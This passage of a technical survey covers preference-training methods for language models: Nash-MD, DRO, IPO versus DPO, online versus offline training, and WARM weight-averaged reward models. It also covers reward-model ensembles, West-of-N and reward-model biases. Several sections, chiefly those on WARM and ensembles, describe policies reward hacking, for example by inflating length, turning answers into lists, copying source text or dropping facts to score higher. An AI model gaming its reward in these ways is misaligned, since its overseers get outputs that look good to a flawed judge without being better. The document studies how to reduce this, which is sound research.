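The proof applies to policies that store a separate probability for each response. For language models, the team used a policy-gradient approximation. The current policy generates one response, and a mixture of the current and reference policies generates another. The reward for the first response is the preference model's estimated probability that it is preferred to the second, minus one-half and a KL penalty.

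They tested this on TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter T5 policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries.

| Policy | Reference policy's weight in the opponent | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | n/a | 99.0% | n/a |
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
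| Nash-MD | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Fixed SFT opponent | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent gave by far the weakest policy, and mixing a small share of the reference policy into the opponent seemed to work best. The results against RLHF vary erratically between neighboring settings, so gaps of a few points may be noise. Munos and colleagues did not present Nash-MD as better than RLHF. Nash-MD learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model, and the team did not tune every setting for each method.

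### DRO: learning from single ratings

Every loss described so far needs two responses to the same prompt, but users of a chat assistant more often see one response and click thumbs up or thumbs down. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) introduces Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) for this kind of data. Its coauthors include Rafailov, first author of DPO, and Azar, first author of IPO.

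DRO starts from the same formula for the best policy, with the prompt-dependent term V(x) written out: r(x, y) − V(x) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). In a pair, V(x) cancels. With one response it remains, so DRO trains a second network to estimate it and minimizes

loss = ½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)))².

In the earlier toy case, the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. For β = 1, V is log(0.8 + 0.2e), or 0.30. The loss on B is zero when log(π/π₀) = 0.70, which raises B's probability from 20% to 40%, the same optimum that RLHF reaches.

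The experiments used scored responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The baseline was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), another method for single ratings, which treats V as the same for every prompt in a batch. DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with a 770-million-parameter T5 policy and 57.5% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. In shorter runs, DRO's win rate against SFT was 76.6% with separate networks for π and V and 55.5% with one shared network.

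The comparison probably favors DRO because it used the numerical scores, while KTO used only whether each score was above or below average. Richemond and colleagues did not test DRO on real user clicks or against DPO, and they acknowledged that their experiments covered few tasks and only small models.

### IPO against DPO since 2023

Later comparisons have not shown that IPO is generally better than DPO. *ConfPO* (2025) lists IPO among several DPO variants with no consistent advantage over the original. It contrasts them with SimPO, which drops the reference policy, averages log-probability over a response's length, and improved on DPO on two chat benchmarks. IPO's finite target also did not prevent over-optimization, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports in all types of direct methods.

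IPO may still help when labels are noisy, as the small activation-probe experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data suggested.

The similar scores do not mean the losses are equivalent. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) converts preference losses to a standard form to find which are the same objective under different names. RSO and two DPO variants for noisy labels, cDPO and rDPO, reduce to DPO, while IPO and SLiC-HF are distinct from DPO and from each other.

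Recent theory has returned to the protection DPO gave up by removing the reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (September 2026) investigated why repeated rounds of DPO usually beat a single offline round. In controlled experiments, he found that a key factor was the separate preference model that labels new pairs in each round. He also proved that such a model allows better control of estimation error than DPO's implicit one. His offline method, DP3O, first trains a preference model and then trains the policy on its probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

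Distilled DPO, from 2024, addresses the same problem with ratings. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), it uses a squared loss like IPO's but fits the margin to the difference between the two responses' ratings. The target is therefore small for a near tie and large for a clear win, whereas IPO uses the same target for both.

IPO is also closely related to Nash learning. Calandriello and colleagues showed that IPO, trained on fresh pairs from the current policy, finds the Nash equilibrium of the preference model through self-play. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the convergence theory beyond policies that store a probability for each response. It proves that this self-play method converges with high probability, but also shows that it may be unstable. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which replaces the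 game with a series of more stable games, each anchored to the solution of the previous one.

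## Online and offline preference training compared

DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF in their original forms learn from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas RLHF samples new responses from the policy throughout training. Offline training is simpler and uses fewer resources, so online sampling is worthwhile only if it produces better policies. In May 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They found that online training gave better policies on four tasks, then tested five explanations for the difference.

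In games or robotics, online learning has a clear advantage because the agent receives the true reward for its own actions. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained on the same preference pairs as the offline method, so the online policy gets no extra human judgement, and an advantage for online training is less obvious.

### Comparing policies at equal KL

The tasks were OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. As in Gao and colleagues' study of over-optimization, a large model played the part of the human raters:

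1. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model, the "gold" preference model, trains on the human preference pairs and then relabels all of them.
2. On the offline route, a 770-million-parameter policy trains directly on the relabeled pairs with the IPO loss.
3. On the online route, a 770-million-parameter preference model trains on the same relabeled pairs. The policy then writes two responses to each prompt, the smaller preference model picks the better one, and the same IPO loss updates the policy.
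4. The gold model compares each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, a policy trained online against the gold model itself.

Both methods started from the same SFT policy, which had been trained on both responses in every pair. Its outputs therefore already resembled the offline data, which should help the offline method.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT policy, which they treated as the budget. They didn't count computing time, though doing so would have favored offline training. For offline training they tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. For online training they used a single setting, taken from extensive earlier tuning on summarization.

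Under both methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimization. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its best policy beat the best offline policy on all four tasks. The gap was largest on summaries and helpfulness, and smaller on harmlessness and the Arena data. The study plots the gap as curves and does not give a single figure for it.

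### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because its data, which come from a series of policies, cover a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Shuffling the pairs left coverage unchanged, but offline training on them then did little better than on the original dataset, except on the Arena data, where it came close to online training. Only heavy shuffling hurt performance. For this loss, it matters that a response enters training at roughly the stage when the policy would produce it.

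To test whether the offline responses were too poor to learn from, the team had the final online policies, which were very good, write both responses in every pair, and the gold model labeled them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT policy. According to IPO's theory, the trained policy should have beaten the policy that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the data can include every possible response.

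Pairs with one response from the SFT policy and one from a partly trained online policy worked about as well as the original pairs, which were close to the SFT policy's output. Pairs with one response from a partly trained online policy and one from a fully trained one worked badly, even though the two responses differed clearly in quality. The responses' closeness to the starting policy mattered more than their quality or the contrast between them.

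The third explanation is that offline policies are worse at telling the better response from the worse one, which is what a preference loss trains them to do. A policy can be used as a classifier by picking the response whose probability has risen more relative to the SFT policy. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy in training, while a separate preference model reached 70% to 90%. But accuracy did not explain the quality of the responses. On the original pairs, online policies classified no better than chance and still gave better answers than offline ones. Among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

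Preferred responses from the dataset became less likely under every method, and their likelihood fell most in offline training, which may explain the difference. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-likelihood of −40, and training moves the preferred one to −45 and the rejected one to −55. The policy now classifies the pair correctly by a wide margin, but it has moved probability away from both responses and toward others that nobody labeled. An online update works on responses the policy is already likely to give, so it changes the policy's output more directly.

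To test whether the contrast between winner and loser was the cause, the team replaced IPO with best-of-2 training, which imitates the better response and ignores the other. Online training still did better, except on the Arena data, but offline training on the shuffled online pairs now matched online training. The data-coverage explanation therefore fails for IPO but largely holds for imitation. This is plausible, since a good response is worth imitating at any stage, while making a response less likely achieves little if the policy no longer gives it.

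Model size was the last possible explanation for the gap between online and offline training. With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, ordinary offline training closed some of the gap, but slowly. Offline training on shuffled online pairs caught up much faster on two of the three tasks tested. The experiments can't show whether the remaining gap would vanish at the size of a commercial model.

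The study used no state-of-the-art models, and it left out PPO because PPO has no natural offline version. Tang and colleagues did not conclude that offline methods must do worse. If developers keep refreshing an offline dataset with the policy's own responses, as ReST does in its Grow steps, the training effectively becomes online.

### Online AI feedback

Any direct loss can use fresh pairs if something can label them quickly enough. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model for this, in work published three months before the Tang study. One training step runs as follows:

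1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. PaLM 2 L compares them in both orders, with the prompt and averaging from RLAIF, and picks a winner.
3. The DPO, IPO or SLiC loss on this pair updates the policy.

The update treats the two responses and the label as fixed data, so it is no more complicated than an offline update. It needs neither a reward model nor PPO's critic.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between the policy and the responses it trains on offline. The responses usually come from a different model, as in SLiC-HF's direct variant, and the policy drifts further from them as it learns. Fine-tuning on the dataset beforehand reduces the initial mismatch but not the drift. On summaries, with Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO's win rate against SFT dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

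For the main comparison, the team chose the best online and offline checkpoints of a PaLM 2 XS policy and showed human raters the responses from each.

| Loss | Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO | Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO | Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO | Summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
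| SLiC | Summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

In a four-way comparison on summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with ties making up the rest.

These margins are much too large to be noise, but the experiment varied the source of the labels as well as the training method. The offline policies learned from human labels, and the online policies learned from labels from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model than the policies themselves. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller annotator models. The table gives online DPO's win rates, as judged by Gemini Pro.

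| Annotator | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

When the annotator was the same size as the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO trained on human labels, although human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. The lead on summaries therefore required a strong annotator as well as fresh samples. On helpful dialogue, a weaker annotator was enough, and a PaLM 2 S policy with labels from the smaller PaLM 2 XS beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time. The Tang study doesn't confound fresh samples with annotator strength, because its online labeler had learned from the same pairs as the offline policy.

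Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with the reward model from RLAIF as the labeler. This version beat RLAIF but won fewer than 30% of comparisons with online DPO labeled by PaLM 2 L. They attribute this to the reward model's fixed training data, which become less relevant as the policy changes. A reward model that learned from PaLM 2 L's labels would also reproduce them imperfectly, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the change in policy.

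Online DPO produced noticeably longer responses, but when the team grouped summaries by length, it still got the highest ratings within each group. The annotator's prompt can control length. Asking PaLM 2 L to favor "helpful and short" responses cut the average from about 120 tokens to 90, and "helpful and very short" cut it to 40. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, still above SFT's 3.19. In RLHF, the same change would require new labels and a new reward model.

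### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues published their method in March 2024. It takes its labels from a trained preference model instead of a prompted language model. The current policy writes two responses, A and B, and the preference model estimates the probability p that A is better. The loss is then

p · (h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p) · (−h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the IPO margin for A over B. The loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 1, a near tie of p = 0.55 gives a target margin of 0.05, and a clear preference of p = 0.95 gives 0.45. An offline pair with a single yes-or-no label would push toward 0.5 in both cases.

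Online IPO has the same equilibrium as Nash learning, but its updates can be less noisy than Nash-MD's because it adjusts the probabilities of both sampled responses, while Nash-MD adjusts only one. Online DPO does not generally share this equilibrium, although the RLHF solution is a stable point for it when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

IPO-MD draws both responses from Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies, in which the reference policy has weight m. Calandriello and colleagues proved that, once training converges, this mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a KL weight of β/(1 − m). At the best setting they found, m = 0.125 and β = 1, that weight is 1.14, so the mixing acts like a slightly stronger KL penalty. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is impractical, so the algorithm approximates this by combining the two models' probabilities one token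 at a time.

The team trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies on prompts from XSum, a news summarization dataset, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model fitted to the Reddit comparisons. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO's summaries won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO, 60.8% against online SLiC, 62.1% against Nash-MD and 79.1% against an RLHF policy. IPO-MD was statistically indistinguishable from online IPO, so the mixing brought no clear gain. Online IPO's lead over online DPO contrasts with the GPO experiments, where the offline losses performed about equally well.

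The comparison with RLHF favors the newer methods. The team chose its RLHF checkpoint by comparing candidates with the SFT policy after 10,000 steps. It then chose every other method's checkpoint, from up to 30,000 steps, by how well it did against that RLHF policy.

Online IPO and online DPO also clearly outperformed their offline versions, but Calandriello and colleagues concede that their set-up heavily favors online training. The SFT policy already wrote good summaries, so the preference model had good responses to compare from the first step. It would have had far fewer if the policy had rarely produced good answers.

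### Cost and repeated rounds

The main argument for offline training is that it takes fewer resources. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), DPO is more efficient than PPO in compute, speed and engineering effort. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 of Google's TPU chips for each online run and 8 for each offline run. Online training also needs labels for its new samples. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, to visibly change a policy's behavior. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated for RLAIF, one label per sample would cost about $15,000 from a language model and $170,000 from people, so online methods rarely use human labels.

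Developers can also compromise between online and offline training by training offline in rounds. After each round, the latest policy generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO runs again. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), mostly from Tsinghua University, measured how much of online training's advantage this recovers. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for programming.

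| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue, score from an outside reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dialogue, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dialogue, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | n/a | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Contest programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

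On general dialogue, repeated rounds of DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO 36% of the time and repeated DPO 28%, with the rest tied. On the safety data, repeated DPO became as safe as PPO but stayed much less helpful. On code, it did worse than the SFT model. Poor labels can't explain this, because test cases showed which programs were correct.

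Xu and colleagues trace DPO's weakness to responses outside its data. In their example, the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the only preference pair says that A beats B. A policy that answers C 90% of the time and A 10% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, since it never answers B. PPO can't reach that policy, because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples and would be infinite for C. Every policy that PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, so DPO's solutions can exploit a wrong preference in every way that PPO's can, and in other ways.

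PPO led only after careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it solved 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half the SFT model's rate. Much larger batches, rescaled rewards and a reference policy that was slowly updated toward the trained one raised this to 44.4%. Some earlier studies that favored DPO may therefore have compared it with a poorly tuned PPO.

Repeated rounds of training were already common in research by then. *RLHF Workflow*, a 2024 recipe for repeated training with a reward model, notes that they were widely reported to beat offline training by a large margin, but that open-source projects still mostly used offline training. Zhang found that the separate preference model also played a role, so fresh responses account for only part of that gain.

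### The judge inside the loop

The quality of an online policy is limited by the accuracy of whatever labels its samples. In the Tang study, the preference model became less accurate during online training as the policy's responses moved away from the pairs the preference model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that more labels on the SFT policy's responses wouldn't necessarily solve this, because even with unlimited data, the best reward model for those responses is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

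They corrected for the shift by retraining the reward model on the original pairs after every 100,000 training samples, which takes no new labels. They weighted each pair by how much more likely the current policy is than the SFT policy to write its two responses. The method also moves the KL anchor to the latest policy at each retraining. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

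| Policy | Task | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B | Short chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

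Offline DPO beat uncorrected online training in three of the six settings, a less one-sided result than the Google studies report. It also did better when labels were scarce, but online methods overtook it with more data. A reward model trained on few pairs scores responses poorly, which is a practical reason to stay offline when labels are scarce. Most of these runs used a single random seed, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

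The correction also accounted for only about a third of the full method's gain over PPO in a separate test on one model. The rest came from moving the anchor, which let the policy move further in stages. PPO won 59.6% of the time, moving the anchor alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also tried weakening PPO's KL penalty, which helped, but less than the full method did.

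The evaluation judge can also be a problem. In the online AI feedback experiments, the judge, Gemini Pro, and the annotator, PaLM 2, were both Google models and might favor similar responses, though human raters confirmed the main results. The Tang study had no human raters, so its gap reflects only how well each policy did according to the gold model.

### Online preference training in 2025 and 2026

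Most later work uses online sampling and tries to make it more efficient or informative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, from June 2026, presents online DPO as the remedy for stale preference pairs. Its version samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and trains the model to prefer the best to the worst. This reintroduces the reward model that DPO was meant to remove, but still doesn't need PPO's critic. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaces binary preferences with scores from an AI judge, which also measure how good each response is.

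A developer with a limited labeling budget must also choose which of the policy's responses to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests selection strategies for online DPO and finds that they improve little on random selection. It uses one language model to label the training pairs and another to evaluate the policies, so that the labeling model's biases don't inflate the final score.

The best annotator may be too expensive to run on every sample. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert judge. Training directly on the expert's scores sets the upper limit on performance, but the researchers consider it impractical for training language models. Instead, they have Haiku 4.5 grade the plans, guided by limited written feedback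 from the expert, and measure how much of the gap to training on the expert's scores this closes.

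## WARM: averaging the weights of reward models

Online training needs a reward model that is hard to exploit. Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM), which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, trains several reward models and averages their parameters into one. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, and in Google's experiments it delayed reward hacking. Google later used an improved version to train Gemma 3.

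### Two causes of reward hacking

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) attribute reward hacking to noisy labels and to the policy's responses drifting away from the reward model's training pairs, a drift the online experiments also showed. On unfamiliar text, a reward model may rely on cues that happened to accompany good answers in its training data. Its scores can also become more extreme, which pushes the policy further away and makes the next scores even less reliable. Validation accuracy on familiar pairs does not reliably reveal this problem.

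Human preference labels are noisy because people get tired, misunderstand the task, or judge by easy cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. AI labels are noisy too. A reward model can memorize wrong labels, and what it learns from them then affects its scores for new responses.

The closest existing remedy was a reward-model ensemble, which averages the scores of several models. This makes the reward more reliable, but the memory and computation it needs grow in proportion to the number of models.

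### How WARM builds a reward model

1. Fine-tune one pre-trained model on example responses, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Train several reward models on the same preference pairs. The runs start from different checkpoints, see the pairs in different orders, and use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (dropout switches off random parts of the network during training).
3. Rank the reward models by their accuracy on pairs from another source, and keep the best M.
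4. Average each parameter across the M models, with equal weights: φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

The team trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each, starting from SFT checkpoints saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They call this use of several checkpoints Baklava, after the diamond shape it makes in a diagram. All ten runs began with the same output layer, which the team trained beforehand to limit shifts in the models' internal features.

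Averaging the parameters of two neural networks would normally ruin both. Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging a unit that detects politeness with one that detects length may give a unit that detects neither. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model largely avoid this because they stay in the same region of parameter space. Along the straight line between two such models, accuracy is at least as high as a weighted average of their accuracies:

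Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) Acc(φ₁) + λ Acc(φ₂), for any λ from 0 to 1.

This property is called linear mode connectivity. If one reward model has an accuracy of 75% and the other 77%, the model with their averaged weights should reach at least 76%. The inequality has been observed in practice but is not a theorem, and it fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random parameters.

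The runs must therefore be similar enough for their weights to be averaged, but different enough to make different mistakes. Averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run worked less well, because the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar to each other.

Ramé and colleagues checked linear mode connectivity on 92,000 pairs of summaries from models that had not written the training pairs. The averaged models were slightly more accurate than the individual ones. In the tests that combined two models, every accuracy was between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging the weights gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging the scores. This is expected when the two models' weights are close, because the score then changes roughly in proportion to the weights.

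### Why the average can beat an ensemble

When the team reversed 25% of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced the reversed labels less often than an ensemble of the same models did, so it had memorized fewer of the errors. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs but more accurate on summaries from new sources. Ramé and colleagues describe the advantage on new sources as large, though it was at most about two percentage points.

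WARM explains how weight averaging differs from ensembling with a simplified two-layer reward model. The first layer detects features of a response, and the second adds them up. If each training run learns a given feature with probability p, then a share p of the models in an ensemble detect and count it, so its weight in the average score is p. In the weight-averaged model, the feature's detector and the matching part of the second layer each have strength p, so the feature's weight is their product, p².

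| Feature | Probability that a run learns it | Weight in an ensemble | Weight in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, such as covering the post's main point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Rare, such as a quirk of some mislabeled pairs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Ratio of common to rare | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

The derivation assumes that features don't overlap, that the input contains almost no noise, and that each run learns a feature fully or not at all. It also assumes an unlimited number of runs and unlimited training data, so that the second layer is optimal for whatever features the first detects. With L layers the weight would be p^L, which for three layers would raise the ratio to 91. Real reward models learn features to varying degrees, and WARM's runs start from the same pre-trained model, so the argument may explain why averaging filters out noise but can't predict by how much.

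Averaging also favors features that many runs learn, whether or not those features are good. If only one run in five learns a sound criterion, averaging weakens it as much as it would weaken a quirk that one run learned from noise.

### Results on Reddit summaries

The experiments used the TL;DR task, with reward models of size PaLM-XXS. The larger PaLM-L, prompted with the RLAIF recipe, generated the preference labels. PaLM-L also judged the final summaries. A separately pre-trained "control" reward model, larger than the ones used in training, provided a second measure.

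In best-of-N sampling, the policy generated up to 1,000 summaries per post. The control model scored the summaries picked by a weight average of two reward models higher than those picked by an ensemble of the same two or by either model alone, and it scored those picked by an average of six higher still. PaLM-L chose the summaries picked by WARM over random SFT summaries up to 92.5% of the time. No other selection method beat the six-model average, with or without reversed labels.

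The reinforcement learning experiments trained PaLM-XS policies with REINFORCE. The control reward rose and then collapsed during training, but averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. Averaging ten models delayed it longer than averaging six but did not raise the peak, possibly because the last four were less accurate. WARM also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, since its policies could move further from the SFT model before reward hacking began.

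After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with the six-model average beat the SFT policy 99.8% of the time. It beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time.

Both figures come from PaLM-L, the AI labeler that also supplied the training labels. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the policy learned to match PaLM-L's preferences, and people might have rated it lower. The 79.4% is more informative because both policies learned from the same labels and were judged by the same model. It supports the claim that the average captured PaLM-L's preferences better than one model did. To save computation, the team tested an ensemble of only two models, so the fair comparison is with the two-model average, which also beat the ensemble.

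### Reward models that make the same mistakes

A month before WARM, another team from Google DeepMind and Google Research published a less optimistic study of ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial parameters and the sample of pre-training text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

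The 25 models were almost equally accurate on preference pairs similar to their training data. The largest averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pre-training each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pre-training agreed more, including about responses that models with different pre-training scored much lower.

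The team compared ensembles of five models that differed in pre-training with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, which would make the median or minimum across models meaningless, so the team added a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. More cautious ways of combining scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation, generally did no better than a simple average.

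The table shows how often best-of-N summaries beat the SFT policy's on TL;DR, using 3-billion-parameter reward models. An 11-billion-parameter reward model was the judge.

| Reward | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pre-training seeds | 90% |

Under reinforcement learning, single reward models were the most prone to reward hacking, and ensembles whose members had different pre-training were the least prone. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, detected more hacking.

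Eisenstein and colleagues also found behaviors that no ensemble prevented. On helpful dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the model's responses after training against the ensemble. TL;DR summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the post. When the reward measured factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer facts that could be wrong.

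The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. Far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

### What averaging can do about shared errors

Averaging weights reduces errors that differ between runs but can do little about errors the runs share. WARM can combine only models with shared pre-training, because linear mode connectivity requires it, and such models formed the weaker ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. An ensemble can mix architectures and pre-training runs. It can also lower the reward where its members disagree, which WARM cannot do because it produces a single score. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect that if every reward model relies on length, the average will too.

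WARM's toy model suggests that averaging weights could give a shared bias more influence relative to useful features. If every run learns to favor length, length has a weight of 1 in both the ensemble and the weight-averaged model. A useful feature that 60% of runs learn has a weight of 0.6 in the ensemble but only 0.36 in the weight-averaged model, so length matters more by comparison. Whether this happens in real reward models is unknown. The WARM experiments tracked reward, KL and win rates, but not summary length.

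Some shared errors come from the pre-trained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, asked reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships.

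The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stabilized. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. WARM's members all start from one pre-trained model, so averaging them would preserve a leaning that comes from that model. In principle, an ensemble of Llama and Gemma reward models could offset part of it, because they lean in opposite directions.

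Ensembles that use less memory have the same problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several output layers share one model, or in which each member adds a small set of trained parameters to a common base. The members of these ensembles have the same pre-training.

### West-of-N: new pairs from the policy's own samples

Better training data can address drift more directly. In *West-of-N* (2024), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, working at Google, had the policy generate 64 responses to a prompt, used an existing preference model to find the best and worst, and added that pair to the reward model's training data. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Extreme pairs are easier to label correctly than random ones. If the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, and the policy can produce a pair in which one response is certain to be preferred, the label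 is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows.

On TL;DR, the team started with half of the human comparisons and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Adding West-of-N pairs raised accuracy on held-out human labels from 70.9% to 72.5%. The win rate of best-of-64 summaries against SFT rose from 85.2% to 90.4%, as judged by a separate preference model. The largest accuracy gain on any dataset was about 2.3%, compared with the gain of about 1% that OpenAI had found from doubling the human data. With only two samples per prompt, the method made the reward model slightly worse, because the preference model also had to label close pairs. The new pairs were also much more similar to what the policy would write than the human-labeled pairs were.

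West-of-N does not remove errors in the preference model. If that model overrated length, it would tend to label a long response as the best of the 64, and the new reward model would learn the same bias from responses that resemble the policy's own. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking at up to 64 samples, but their gains were smaller when the starting model was less accurate.

### Reward-model bias in 2026

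Reward models have improved since WARM, but biases persist. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with either a concise or a wordy correct answer. An older model favored wordy answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to avoid that bias, instead picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", and hedging a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

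Fein and colleagues argue that ensembles make rewards steadier overall but can't remove a specific bias. They instead compute the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for two kinds of answers, such as wordy and concise ones, and remove that direction before the final layer produces a score. This reduced biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, which don't correspond to a single direction.

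*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthens a signal that should matter, how well a response reveals the prompt it answers. The method trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the response. Using the reconstruction error in reward-model training raised accuracy on the original RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%.

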